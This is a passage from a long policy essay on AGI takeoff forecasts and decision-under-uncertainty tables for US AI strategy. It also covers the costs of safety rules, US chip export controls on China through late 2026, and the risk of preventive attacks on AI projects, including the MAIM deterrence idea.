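His warning about policy has held up better. He thought the Biden administration had so far balanced the benefits of chip restrictions against the risk of conflict, and he feared that belief in imminent superintelligence would push it towards extremes. That belief seems to have changed policy advice more than policy itself. The call for a Manhattan Project for AGI came fourteen months after his warning, but the government did not take it up and has since loosened some of its chip controls.

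O'Shaughnessy wanted leaders to put other problems first until evidence emerged that superintelligence was more than science fiction, but he did not say what evidence would be enough. The measurements of AI's contribution to AI research suggest that the feedback loop is getting stronger but probably can't yet sustain itself. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether that is the evidence he asked for.

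Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally against relying on forecasts. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Neither method works for catastrophic risks from AI, because there are no similar past events and no precise model. The probabilities people give are personal judgements and often differ by orders of magnitude. The same criticism applies to estimates of the probability that a lead in AI would be decisive.

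This is a good reason to distrust precise numbers, but governments often have to act without well-grounded ones. O'Shaughnessy himself compares the question of superintelligence to predicting whether China will invade Taiwan. Nobody can calculate the odds of that invasion from similar ones either, yet defence ministries still have to decide how many ships to buy.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the asteroid YR4 to explain what they mean by a speculative risk. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later observations settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is similar because the real risk may be zero and research could help show whether it is. They therefore want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal, for example by monitoring how people use AI and how it fails.

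Astronomers had seven years to look again at YR4. If they had found the asteroid two months before a possible impact, a 2% chance of it hitting would have been a reason to start evacuating people. So the right response to uncertainty depends on how much time is left, which is what people disagree about when they disagree about AI timelines.

Horowitz and Kahn object that researchers can't agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows where the race ends. In a later essay summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor likewise say that AGI is not a clear threshold that anyone can act on. This vagueness is a serious problem for a law or budget that depends on the term. It does less to weaken the fear of domination, which doesn't strictly depend on AGI.

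The vagueness of the term AGI does make it easy to misuse in argument. The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because people use it to justify almost any cost. Similarly, the US government spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative in the 1980s, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI, and the programme failed by its own standards.

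### Policies for either future

Sullivan and Feldman's scheme of eight worlds is the most careful attempt to plan without first deciding which forecast is right. Besides testing each policy across the worlds, they want the government to guard against the worst outcomes even in worlds it thinks improbable. Intelligence agencies would watch how fast AI is improving, how quickly rivals copy it and where China is investing, and would revise the odds of each world. The government would keep a plan ready for each one.

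Sullivan and Feldman list things that are useful in nearly all eight worlds: computing power, energy, robotics, advanced manufacturing, basic research, skilled people, allies and risk management. Horowitz and Kahn, who think superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, also want more spending on research and electricity, which they note would also bring more advanced AI closer.

Narayanan and Kapoor's list of "no regret" policies includes early-warning systems, accident reporting, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government and more international cooperation on AI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds a competitive reason for such policies. He argues that countries are competing over net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. For example, a careful country that gains 8 from AI and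 loses 1 to accidents would be ahead of a less careful one that gains 10 and loses 4.

Other policies help in one future and do harm in the other. Narayanan and Kapoor favour freely available models and competition between AI companies, because these make society less dependent on any one system. They admit that this approach could make a superintelligence harder to control. Limiting who can have powerful AI, which for them includes export controls, might contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power in a few companies if AI is a normal technology. They don't expect a compromise between the two approaches to work. For now, they recommend cautiously pursuing openness while preparing to change course.

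That recommendation is sensible if you think AI is normal, but it depends on that belief and is hard to reverse. A government can cancel a training course for officials next year, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Takeoff beliefs therefore matter most for decisions that would help in one future, harm in the other and can't be undone.

### What each mistake would cost

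A table of regrets can show when two people with different forecasts should still agree on policy. A policy's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best policy for the world that actually arrives. Suppose there are two possible worlds. In the decisive-lead world, which has probability *p*, a fast takeoff lets whoever is ahead dominate the rest. In the gradual world, AI spreads over decades.

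A government has three options. It can sprint, putting money, power and talent into reaching AGI first. It can prioritize diffusion and leave the frontier to private companies. Or it can hedge by promoting adoption while protecting the laboratories from spies, watching for signs of takeoff and keeping enough frontier capacity to change course. The regret values below are invented.

| Policy | Decisive-lead world | Gradual world | Average if *p* = 10% | Average if *p* = 40% | Average if *p* = 70% |
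|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 0 | 6 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Diffusion first | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Hedge | 3 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

The average regret is 6(1 − *p*) for sprinting, 10*p* for diffusion first, and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) for the hedge, which simplifies to 2 + *p*. The hedge has lower average regret than diffusion first when *p* is above 2/9, about 22%, and lower average regret than sprinting when *p* is below 4/7, about 57%.

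If Ellis puts *p* at 55% and Grant puts it at 25%, they disagree a great deal about the future but should both choose the hedge, so their superior could stop asking them about takeoff. If Ellis says 40% and Grant says 10%, the gap is the same, but Grant should now put diffusion first, so the forecast affects which policy to choose.

Without the hedge, forecasts would matter more. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, argues that American strategy should depend on which camp is right. He thinks the United States should commit fully to pursuing AGI if it is imminent, and do almost the opposite if the sceptics are right. A government that had to choose between sprinting and putting diffusion first would switch at a probability of 37.5%, so Ellis, at 55%, and Grant, at 25%, would give it opposite advice.

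Someone who refuses to estimate *p* at all could choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. That is again the hedge, with a maximum regret of 3, compared with 6 for sprinting and 10 for diffusion first. This rule may suit critics who think the probabilities are meaningless, but they would still have to say how bad each mistake would be, and beliefs about takeoff affect that too.

Suppose the stakes in the decisive-lead world are ten times as high because the loser would be permanently dominated. Regret in that world rises to 100 for diffusion first and to 30 for the hedge. The hedge is then best only when *p* is between about 3% and 12%, and the government should sprint if *p* is higher. So telling supporters of racing that takeoff is uncertain seldom changes their minds.

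### Objections to setting takeoff aside

If the original numbers are right, a government that puts diffusion first is acting as though *p* were below 22%, even if it has never discussed takeoff. A critic who recommends diffusion first because the future is unknowable is therefore relying on an unstated estimate of *p*. Critics who openly say that takeoff will be slow, or who recommend a hedge, avoid this inconsistency.

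Waiting for proof can also leave too little time to act. If it takes a year to secure the laboratories against foreign spies and a takeoff lasts six months, a government that starts during the takeoff will finish too late. The AI Futures Project objects for similar reasons to postponing work on dangers on the grounds that they aren't yet immediate.

Good monitoring partly resolves this objection. Suppose a government that puts diffusion first has an even chance of noticing a takeoff early enough to limit its regret to 3, the same as the hedge. Its average regret in the decisive-lead world falls from 10 to 6.5, and diffusion first is better than the hedge until *p* reaches about 36%, instead of 22%. The calculation ignores false alarms, which could push a government into an unnecessary race. But it shows that early warning can be very useful even to people who doubt that a takeoff will happen.

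A third objection is that AI progress in 2025 and 2026 exceeded many expectations. Horowitz and Kahn wrote in 2025 that GPT-5 looked like a normal advance and that the best models still had many of the weaknesses of 2022 models, such as shallow reasoning and poor long-term memory. Within a year, AISI was recording unusually large jumps in cyber capability. Governments can also adopt AI faster than expected. The AI Futures Project had imagined the Pentagon signing large contracts with AI companies in late 2026, but by the summer of 2025 the Pentagon had signed contracts worth $800 million with four of them.

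These surprises should make people less confident that AI will soon stop improving. They are weaker evidence against the claim that its effects will spread slowly, because many of them involved AI's performance on tests. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, that is weak evidence that it can do a lawyer's job. Better evidence would come from AI research, where workers report real gains in productivity, though probably not yet enough for an intelligence explosion.

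The objections show that a government can't ignore takeoff, but not that it should race. The table gives sprinting a regret of 0 in the decisive-lead world, which assumes that hurrying doesn't make the winner much more likely to lose control of its AI. If that added danger makes the result of sprinting worse by 4, the hedge becomes the best policy in that world, with a regret of 0, compared with 1 for sprinting and 7 for diffusion first. Sprinting is then worse than the hedge in both worlds, so no value of *p* can justify it. The hedge still beats diffusion first only when *p* is above 22%.

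Someone who is convinced that takeoff will be fast may therefore have good reason to abandon a diffusion-first policy but no reason to sprint. Sullivan and Feldman face this problem when they consider a world where superintelligence is coming, copying is hard and China is racing. They say Washington might have to consider a new Manhattan Project, but also that preventing a loss of control would become central and that the two countries might agree to limit development. The same forecast could thus support either speeding up or limiting development. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that if superintelligence came within reach, planners could add to the scheme the question of whether it would be beneficial or dangerous. It would be better to ask this earlier, since the answer largely determines whether a government should hurry.

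The same policy can also follow from opposite forecasts. *AI is not normal technology*, another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI's effects may be gradual only at first. It still says that some of their policy conclusions may be right, because if AI is not normal, it matters even more that defences keep up with attackers.

### How far apart the forecasters are

Many leaders of the largest AI laboratories expect models to keep improving predictably as companies add computing power and data. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that if they are right, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years. By contrast, an article in Lawfare reports that surveyed AI researchers do not put the chance of full automation of labour at 50% until the 2100s. It adds that even a ten-year delay beyond 2027 would change which policies make sense.

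Part of this gap comes from differences between the questions. An AI could be far better than any human at science while people still preferred human nurses and judges, so full automation of labour might come long after superintelligence. At the other extreme, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the question defines parity by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science, which are weak evidence of effects on the economy.

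Researchers also disagree about whether current methods will lead to AGI. In a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers reported by the AI Now Institute, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey appeared in March 2025, before the latest jumps in capability, and respondents were asked about this one route to AGI, not about when AGI would arrive. Someone could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI soon if they think AI itself will help find the missing ideas.

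Individuals also change their minds. According to Horowitz and Kahn, Eric Schmidt said at the start of the summer of 2025 that people were underestimating AI, and later that they had become too obsessed with superintelligent systems. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* mentions a newspaper article in which Schmidt and Selina Xu urged Americans to stop obsessing over AGI. Schmidt had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy* earlier in 2025. The two positions may be compatible, since one can worry about superintelligence and still want people to use today's AI, but officials who based their priorities on his public statements would have struggled to keep up with his changes in emphasis.

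Drexel thinks lasting dominance is unlikely, partly because even many optimistic researchers now doubt a takeoff, and partly because Chinese models trail American ones by only months. His second reason depends on the first, since a few months could matter a great deal if takeoff were fast.

None of these forecasts is an estimate of *p*. For a lead to be decisive, AGI has to arrive soon, takeoff has to be fast, and the leader has to be able to turn its advantage into lasting power. Suppose Grant gives these steps chances of 60%, 40% and 40%, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. His *p* is about 10%, and he should put diffusion first. A colleague who says 80%, 60% and 60% gets about 29% and should hedge. Ellis says 90%, 80% and 80%, which gives about 58%, just enough to favour sprinting if hurrying is safe. Grant and Ellis both think AGI will probably arrive soon, and they differ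 more about what would happen afterwards. Their superior would therefore learn more by asking for all three numbers than by asking for a date.

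## Speeding up at home and restricting China's chips

Some policies for staying ahead of China make sense under both Grant's and Ellis's numbers, and others only under Ellis's. Without using force, a government can help companies get electricity and building permits, spend public money on AI, loosen regulation, or keep China from getting advanced chips.

### Power, permits and public money

The case for faster permitting depends on the weakest assumptions. Helen Toner, then interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in a September 2025 podcast interview with Robert Wiblin that in the United States "permitting is a nightmare, and our grid is struggling". Fixing these problems would make computing cheaper whether takeoff is fast or slow.

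The forecast does affect where to build, because a power line that takes eight years to finish is no use to someone who expects AGI in three. The Gulf states have land and energy now, and the United States has approved data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's chips. But both countries are autocracies whose rulers have close ties to China's leaders. Toner thinks the deals might have few drawbacks if the United States controlled the sites as fully as it controls its military bases. She would worry more if the host governments could use the chips themselves. So would people who think computing power will decide which states dominate, though they are also the people who most want the extra capacity.

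The case for public funding of basic research doesn't depend on takeoff either, since companies tend to neglect work that their competitors can use for free. But takeoff does matter to the case for a state-run project to build AGI, which depends on it. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* notes that two months after a congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program", the Stargate project announced $500 billion of private capital. When companies can raise that much, a shortage of money is a poor reason for the state to take over.

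A state project could pool the companies' chips, though. If the government merged three companies with equal computing power, the merged project could train a model with three times as much computing power as any of them had alone. At the recent growth rate of four- to fivefold a year, that is a head start of about nine months. The gain comes only once, and a year of lawsuits and reorganisation would use it up. Nine months might be decisive in a fast takeoff, but in a slow one it would hardly justify ending competition between the companies.

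Even people who expect a fast takeoff have doubts about such projects. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* says that people propose a Manhattan Project or a "CERN for AI" with little discussion of how to create such an institution, or how to get out of it once AGI exists.

### What safety rules cost

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which its supporters said the country needed to beat China. The ban never became law. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the reasoning behind it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He thinks this belief depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that deregulation produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows innovation, and that the extra speed makes the country safer.

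Against the first assumption, Abiri says the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That gap is in scores, and how many months it represents depends on how fast scores rise. A two percent gap is two months if the best score rises by one percent a month, but eight months if it rises by a quarter of a percent a month. The gap can also widen again. DeepSeek released its R1 model three months after OpenAI's comparable o1, yet by September 2025 Toner put the American lead at about nine months or more.

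Abiri also argues that trading permanent safety for temporary speed makes no sense when advantages disappear within months. This argument mainly convinces people who already expect a slow takeoff, since a few months could be decisive in a fast one. To persuade Ellis, he would have to show that the rules cause very little delay.

Scott Alexander's estimate of 1% to 2%, or about five days at most, comes closer to showing that. On Astral Codex Ten, he also guesses that the next round of rules (independent audits and checks on where chips are) would cost "maybe another 1%". One reader replies that location checks would mean redesigning how companies sell chips and run data centres. Alexander admits he doesn't know the details, so the reader may well be right. But even if the rules cost 20%, ten times his upper estimate, American developers would lose less than two months, and their tenfold advantage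 over China in computing power would become eightfold.

This arithmetic assumes that a rule takes up a share of a country's computing power, but some rules would cap the size of training runs instead. Another reader mentions a common proposal to limit training runs to the computing power used for the last set of frontier models. If the United States froze its training runs at today's size while China started at a tenth of that and grew four- to fivefold a year, China would catch up in about 18 months. A third reader therefore separates "light" rules, which a country can sensibly adopt alone, from "heavy" ones, such as a halt to frontier development, which make little sense without an international agreement. Alexander's estimate is plausible for light rules but doesn't apply to heavy ones.

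The industry seldom makes that distinction in its reply. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google's claim that policy decisions will determine the outcome of a global competition. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Companies could make the better argument that a percentage of computing power doesn't account for delays, legal uncertainty and rules that differ from state to state.

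Abiri answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that good regulation often helps innovation. But most of the research he cites is about environmental rules, and a carmaker facing a new emissions standard usually has years to adapt. A reader of Astral Codex Ten offers the European Union as a counterexample, because it said its AI law would help it compete, yet its AI industry is still weak. Another reader replies that Europe had trouble with technology long before that law. Neither environmental rules nor Europe's experience is much evidence of how a testing requirement would affect a frontier laboratory.

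It also matters who has to follow the rules. Alexander describes a 2024 Colorado law under which schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions must assess it every year for discrimination. Such a law could slow adoption without delaying training runs. Grant has reason to worry about it because he thinks adoption decides the contest, but Ellis doesn't, because his argument is about the race to AGI. A company that cites that race when it opposes rules for hospitals is using Ellis's argument where it doesn't apply.

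Abiri's third argument, that deregulation would make disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons more dangerous, doesn't depend on takeoff speed. But American rules don't bind Chinese developers, and people anywhere can download Chinese models that are only months behind. A safeguard on American models therefore mostly gives societies more time to prepare. Toner calls the period between when a dangerous capability is foreseen and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Some protections last longer. For example, companies that make DNA to order can stop a would-be attacker by screening their customers, whichever country's AI gave the advice.

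### Chip policy since 2022

According to Freethink's *Governing AGI*, in December 2024 the US government extended its October 2022 chip controls to high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data, and to more chipmaking equipment. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued rules for nearly the whole world. The rules, which also covered model weights, would have given close allies fairly free access to advanced chips, most other countries limited access, and China almost none. The Trump administration rescinded them.

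In December 2025, months after his administration lifted its ban on selling China the H20, Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200, with the government taking 25% of the sales. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) puts the H200 roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best. Under a January 2026 rule, officials began reviewing licence applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the rule's conditions, including that shipments to China not exceed half of what American customers received and that independent laboratories in the United States test the chips.

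By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 Nvidia H200s and similar AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had requested, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. That number is close to the million or so AI chips that China added in all of 2024.

Few of the H200s reached China, because Beijing held them back. In July the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China approved its first deliveries in August. Companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

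On 16 November the Commerce Department acted to close two loopholes in the controls. New rules require exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* says the rules also cover advanced chips that manufacturers such as Samsung and TSMC make to Chinese designs. It reports that the rules took effect that Thursday, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says the data-centre rule is delayed by 90 days.

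The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, without saying why. Later that week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said older chips needed no further restrictions. On 29 November Trump said he didn't want China to have Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress*. By early December, American policy still allowed licensed sales of older chips to China, but Nvidia had stopped making those sales.

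### What the controls are for

Toner says there has been very little agreement on what the controls are meant to achieve. "China bad" was one of the few things people in Washington could agree on, so they could support a policy that hurt China without saying how they would know if it was working. Supporters have at least four aims.

| Aim | What the controls must do | Does it need a fast takeoff? | Can the US sell older chips? |
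|---|---|---|---|
| Delay China's AGI | Hold down China's total computing power until the US has AGI | Yes, if the delay is to be decisive | No, except in small numbers |
| Limit China's military | Keep even a few thousand chips from the armed forces | No | Only to buyers who won't pass them on |
| Keep a commercial edge | Keep Chinese chipmakers and cloud companies behind | No | Yes, if sales take customers from Chinese chipmakers |
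| Buy time for safety | Lengthen the lead so that the US can slow down | No, but it needs dangerous AI to be near | No, except in small numbers |

The Commerce Department's chip approvals are hard to defend as a way to limit China's military, but quite easy to defend as a way to win customers. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all three companies as having ties to the Chinese military. If a military programme needed 5,000 chips, it could get them from less than 1% of the approved total.

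The aim also affects what to restrict. Toner thinks the strongest case was always for controlling the machines that make chips, because China can't easily replace them. She thinks policy mistakenly shifted to the chips themselves, and that the government implemented the machine controls poorly. Her criticism is most convincing if AGI is a decade away, since those machines determine what China can make in the 2030s. If AGI is two years away, chips delivered this year matter more than factories China hasn't built yet.

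The political scientist Henry Farrell, writing in Programmable Mutter, thought the January 2025 rules were meant to keep the most advanced AI from China and to leave most other countries enough access to calm American chip companies. New Savanna's *Henry Farrell* (2025) quotes his account of five bets behind the rules. The two bets about technology are that more computing power keeps producing better AI and that AGI is close enough for a short lead to become a lasting one. The other three are that export controls work, that the government can run them, and that politicians will keep supporting them.

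The political bet failed first, when the Trump administration rescinded the rules. The bet on capacity also looks doubtful. Bessent said he was frustrated by how long the Commerce Department took to restrict exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*.

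Farrell himself doubted that AGI was near. But controls can succeed even if some of the five bets fail. Without the bet on AGI, they could still limit China's military or protect a commercial edge. Even if some chips get through, controls can raise China's costs.

### Whether the controls have slowed China

Toner says the controls have made it very difficult for Chinese companies to get enough computing power to match their American competitors. Chen Jing, an analyst quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, thinks Chinese companies could keep their current operations going for six to twelve months on the H20s and H200s they have, but he expects more trouble with training the next flagship models, which takes thousands of chips working together reliably for months. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with a reason to play down the harm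 from American controls, so the fact that it published his prediction is some evidence for Toner's claim.

It is harder to measure how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI, partly because until November 2026 Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they couldn't import. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in its last reported quarter, a rate of less than $10 billion a year. If the forecast is roughly right, rented chips mattered several times as much as licensed imports.

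So when a Chinese model comes close to the American frontier, it doesn't show that the controls worked or that a country can do without advanced chips, since the model's makers may have rented them. The November rule should provide a better test. Moonshot has already cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Blackwell chips. If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year or two, that will be fairly good evidence that a lack of computing power was holding them back, although better protection against distillation could have the same effect.

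The main argument against controls comes from Huang, who told Trump that it was better for China to depend on American chips than to do without them. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they might not otherwise have had, and James reports that domestic chips had taken over the Chinese market by the time the H200 arrived.

But China has to be willing to depend on American chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Toner's centre, says China had largely refused deliveries of H200s even before Nvidia stopped shipping them. The 25% fee that helped make the sales acceptable in Washington also made Beijing more suspicious of the chips. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says Beijing reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities because the chips had to pass through the United States for Washington to collect the fee.

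China's dependence on American chips also gives the United States power only if a cutoff would hurt China in time. Chips that Nvidia has already delivered would keep working, and Chen estimates that China's existing stock would last six to twelve months. A six-month takeoff might be over by then. If takeoff is slow, the United States could stop selling and wait for the shortage to take effect. Huang's argument therefore works best if takeoff is slow, and it is stronger if Washington sells China older chips but withholds the machines China needs to make its own.

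### What the sales say about Washington's beliefs

Suppose an official accepts the four premises behind racing and thinks computing power largely determines the lead. A sale that doubled China's computing power would cut a tenfold American advantage to fivefold. At recent growth rates, that is like shortening the lead by five and a half months, whereas Alexander's safety rules would shorten it by about five days. Alexander points out that some of the people who most loudly oppose safety rules because of the race also support Nvidia's chip exports, which could reduce the lead by far more than the rules would.

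The money would be a poor reason for that official to approve the sales, since a 25% share of $2.4 billion is $600 million, which is very little in return for a greater risk of permanent foreign domination. Nvidia didn't need the sales much, since they made up about 2% of its revenue that quarter. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said the November rules would not reduce the company's overall revenue because other buyers were waiting for its newest chips.

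So the government as a whole probably doesn't hold the race premises, or doesn't hold them firmly. Its policy of keeping the newest chips from China while licensing older ones fits the commercial aim much better. The administration has also cut science funding and deterred skilled immigrants, although a government racing to AGI would want those scientists. Toner counts these measures among the most damaging things the administration has done to American competitiveness.

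Officials might instead think the American lead is so large that older chips can't threaten it, though that is hard to believe when the lead is measured in months. Toner thinks the administration has factions with different priorities and no coherent plan, which would explain why the Commerce Department approved the sales while Republican committee chairmen attacked them. The timing of the November rule also suggests a political cause. It came days after Huang resigned over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive (he has since returned to the job), not after any new finding about how fast AI was improving.

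Beijing's conduct also suggests that it doesn't think a few months would decide everything. If it did, it probably would not have left 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. But it may have given up less than it appears, because Chinese companies could still use advanced chips in other countries.

The race premises could still be true, and Washington could be making a terrible mistake by selling the chips. But an official who defends the sales can't consistently say that the race leaves no time for a safety test. Someone who believes in the race has good reason to want both chip controls and light safety rules, because the controls might add months to the lead and the rules would use up only days of it.

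## Sabotage, preventive attack and deterrence

Chip controls slow a rival by denying it the chips it needs. A government that took the race premises literally, and so believed that coming second meant permanent subjection, might see damaging the rival's AI project by force as rational if export controls and diplomacy had failed.

Suppose American leaders see a 40% chance that China will reach AGI first and dominate the United States. They think an attack on China's data centres would cut that chance to 20% but carry a 5% risk of nuclear war. Attacking is then the better choice unless nuclear war would be more than four times as bad as Chinese domination. Anyone who believed "Better dead than Red" would have to attack. If the attack caused only a short delay and cut the chance from 40% to 38%, it would make sense only if Chinese domination were more than two and a half times as bad as nuclear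 war.

This conclusion is alarming, but its premises may still be true. Whether AGI brings dominance depends on the technology and on how other states respond. Supporters of racing can consistently reject force if they think an attack would fail or that nuclear war would be worse than losing the race.

The inference counts more heavily against racing, because Chinese leaders can draw it too. Suppose that hurrying raises America's chance of reaching AGI first from 60% to 75%, but also creates a 20% chance that China permanently disables the American programme. America's chance of coming first is then back to 60%, and it has also taken on a risk of war. Anyone who accepts the premises therefore has to treat the rival's reaction as a drawback of racing.

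Governments have reasoned this way before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not attack, and it survived China's acquisition of the bomb. That is some evidence that leaders exaggerate such dangers, but the comparison with AGI is limited because nobody expected China's first bombs to let it rule the world.

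### Promises that a stronger state could break

Two states that would both lose by fighting should be able to find a deal they both prefer to war. James Fearon explained in a 1995 article why they sometimes fail. A state that expects to become much stronger can promise to treat its rival well, but can't bind itself to do so once it has the power to break the promise. The rival may therefore fight while it still can. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and a war that starts for this reason a preventive war. Fearon himself doubts that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence.

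Suppose the United States and China divide benefits worth 100 a year for the next 20 years. If China fought now, it could expect 40 a year, net of the war's costs, or 800 in total. If the United States gets AGI in a year, China can expect only 5 a year after that. Even if the United States gave China the whole 100 in the first year, China would end up with 195, so it would do better to fight now.

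If China's prospects in a war instead decline gradually, from 40 a year to 5 over the 20 years, waiting one year reduces what China could gain by fighting by less than 75. Washington can offer China more than that out of the year's 100, so peace is possible every year, even though China ends up just as weak. The commitment problem is therefore much worse if takeoff is fast.

Nuclear weapons make fighting less attractive. In the sudden-shift example, China would do better to wait than to fight if a war left it with less than about 10 a year, and a nuclear war could easily leave it with less than that.

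In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney considers whether the United States could bind itself by building an AI that refused to help overthrow foreign governments and blocked any attempt to create an AI without that rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit, and Beijing would also need a way to verify it. Delaney adds that even a dominant United States might leave China alone, because a confrontation would use up resources, interrupt trade and perhaps expose American cities to any surviving Chinese warheads. This makes China's subjection less certain, but Chinese leaders would have to stake their survival on how the United States judged its own interests.

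### How likely an attack is

Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no concrete evidence of it. Their disbelief makes an early attack unlikely, but it could end quickly. If a rival's AI were visibly improving itself, leaders might start to believe in the danger just when they had the least time for diplomacy.

Nuclear weapons are a more durable restraint. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks as harmless as training a model. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. American leaders had photographs of the missiles then, whereas a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are doing.

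An attack might also fail. A laboratory can keep copies of its models in several places, and a government that feared an attack could hide its project or spread it across many sites. The attacker would then have started a war and delayed the project by perhaps a few months.

An attack on AI infrastructure may be most likely during a war that begins for another reason. Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Delaney notes that strikes on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if the country were already fighting China over Taiwan. Fighting there could also cut off American laboratories' chip supply, even if no one attacked a data centre.

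Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. According to Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, their analysis depends on four factors: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, whether force would prevent it, what they would lose by using force, and whether they think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage. Those beliefs are very close to the premises for racing.

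*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports similar findings from a series of RAND exercises in which human participants considered how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants who believed AGI gave a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. This suggests that the belief affects the advice people give, though an exercise can't show what a president would do.

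Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to protect its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This is plausible, because a state that has AGI has seen what it can do and may expect its AI to help it win, while a state without AGI would be attacking a stronger enemy over something it had never seen. If they are right, winning the race would not remove the danger of war, since the winner would have to decide whether to let the loser catch up. The United States is ahead, so it could face that decision.

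### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Two months after his "AI War" advertisement, Alexandr Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt. The paper warns that rivals would attack an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence and disable it before it was finished. They would do so because the project would threaten them if it stayed under American control and would threaten everyone if it didn't.

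They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would lead to its own destruction. They say MAIM already exists, because sabotaging a large AI project is easier than protecting one. Its data centres are easy to see from space, and those above ground can't withstand modern missiles. Building underground could take three to five times as long and would still leave the project exposed to spies and hackers. A project would also need to satisfy every capable rival, since any one of them could disable it.

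The strategy relies on escalating responses. A state would begin by spying on the rival project and could then sabotage it covertly. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres or power plants, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes will probably be unnecessary, because a state that expects sabotage should give up its bid for dominance, much as nuclear powers refrain from attacking each other.

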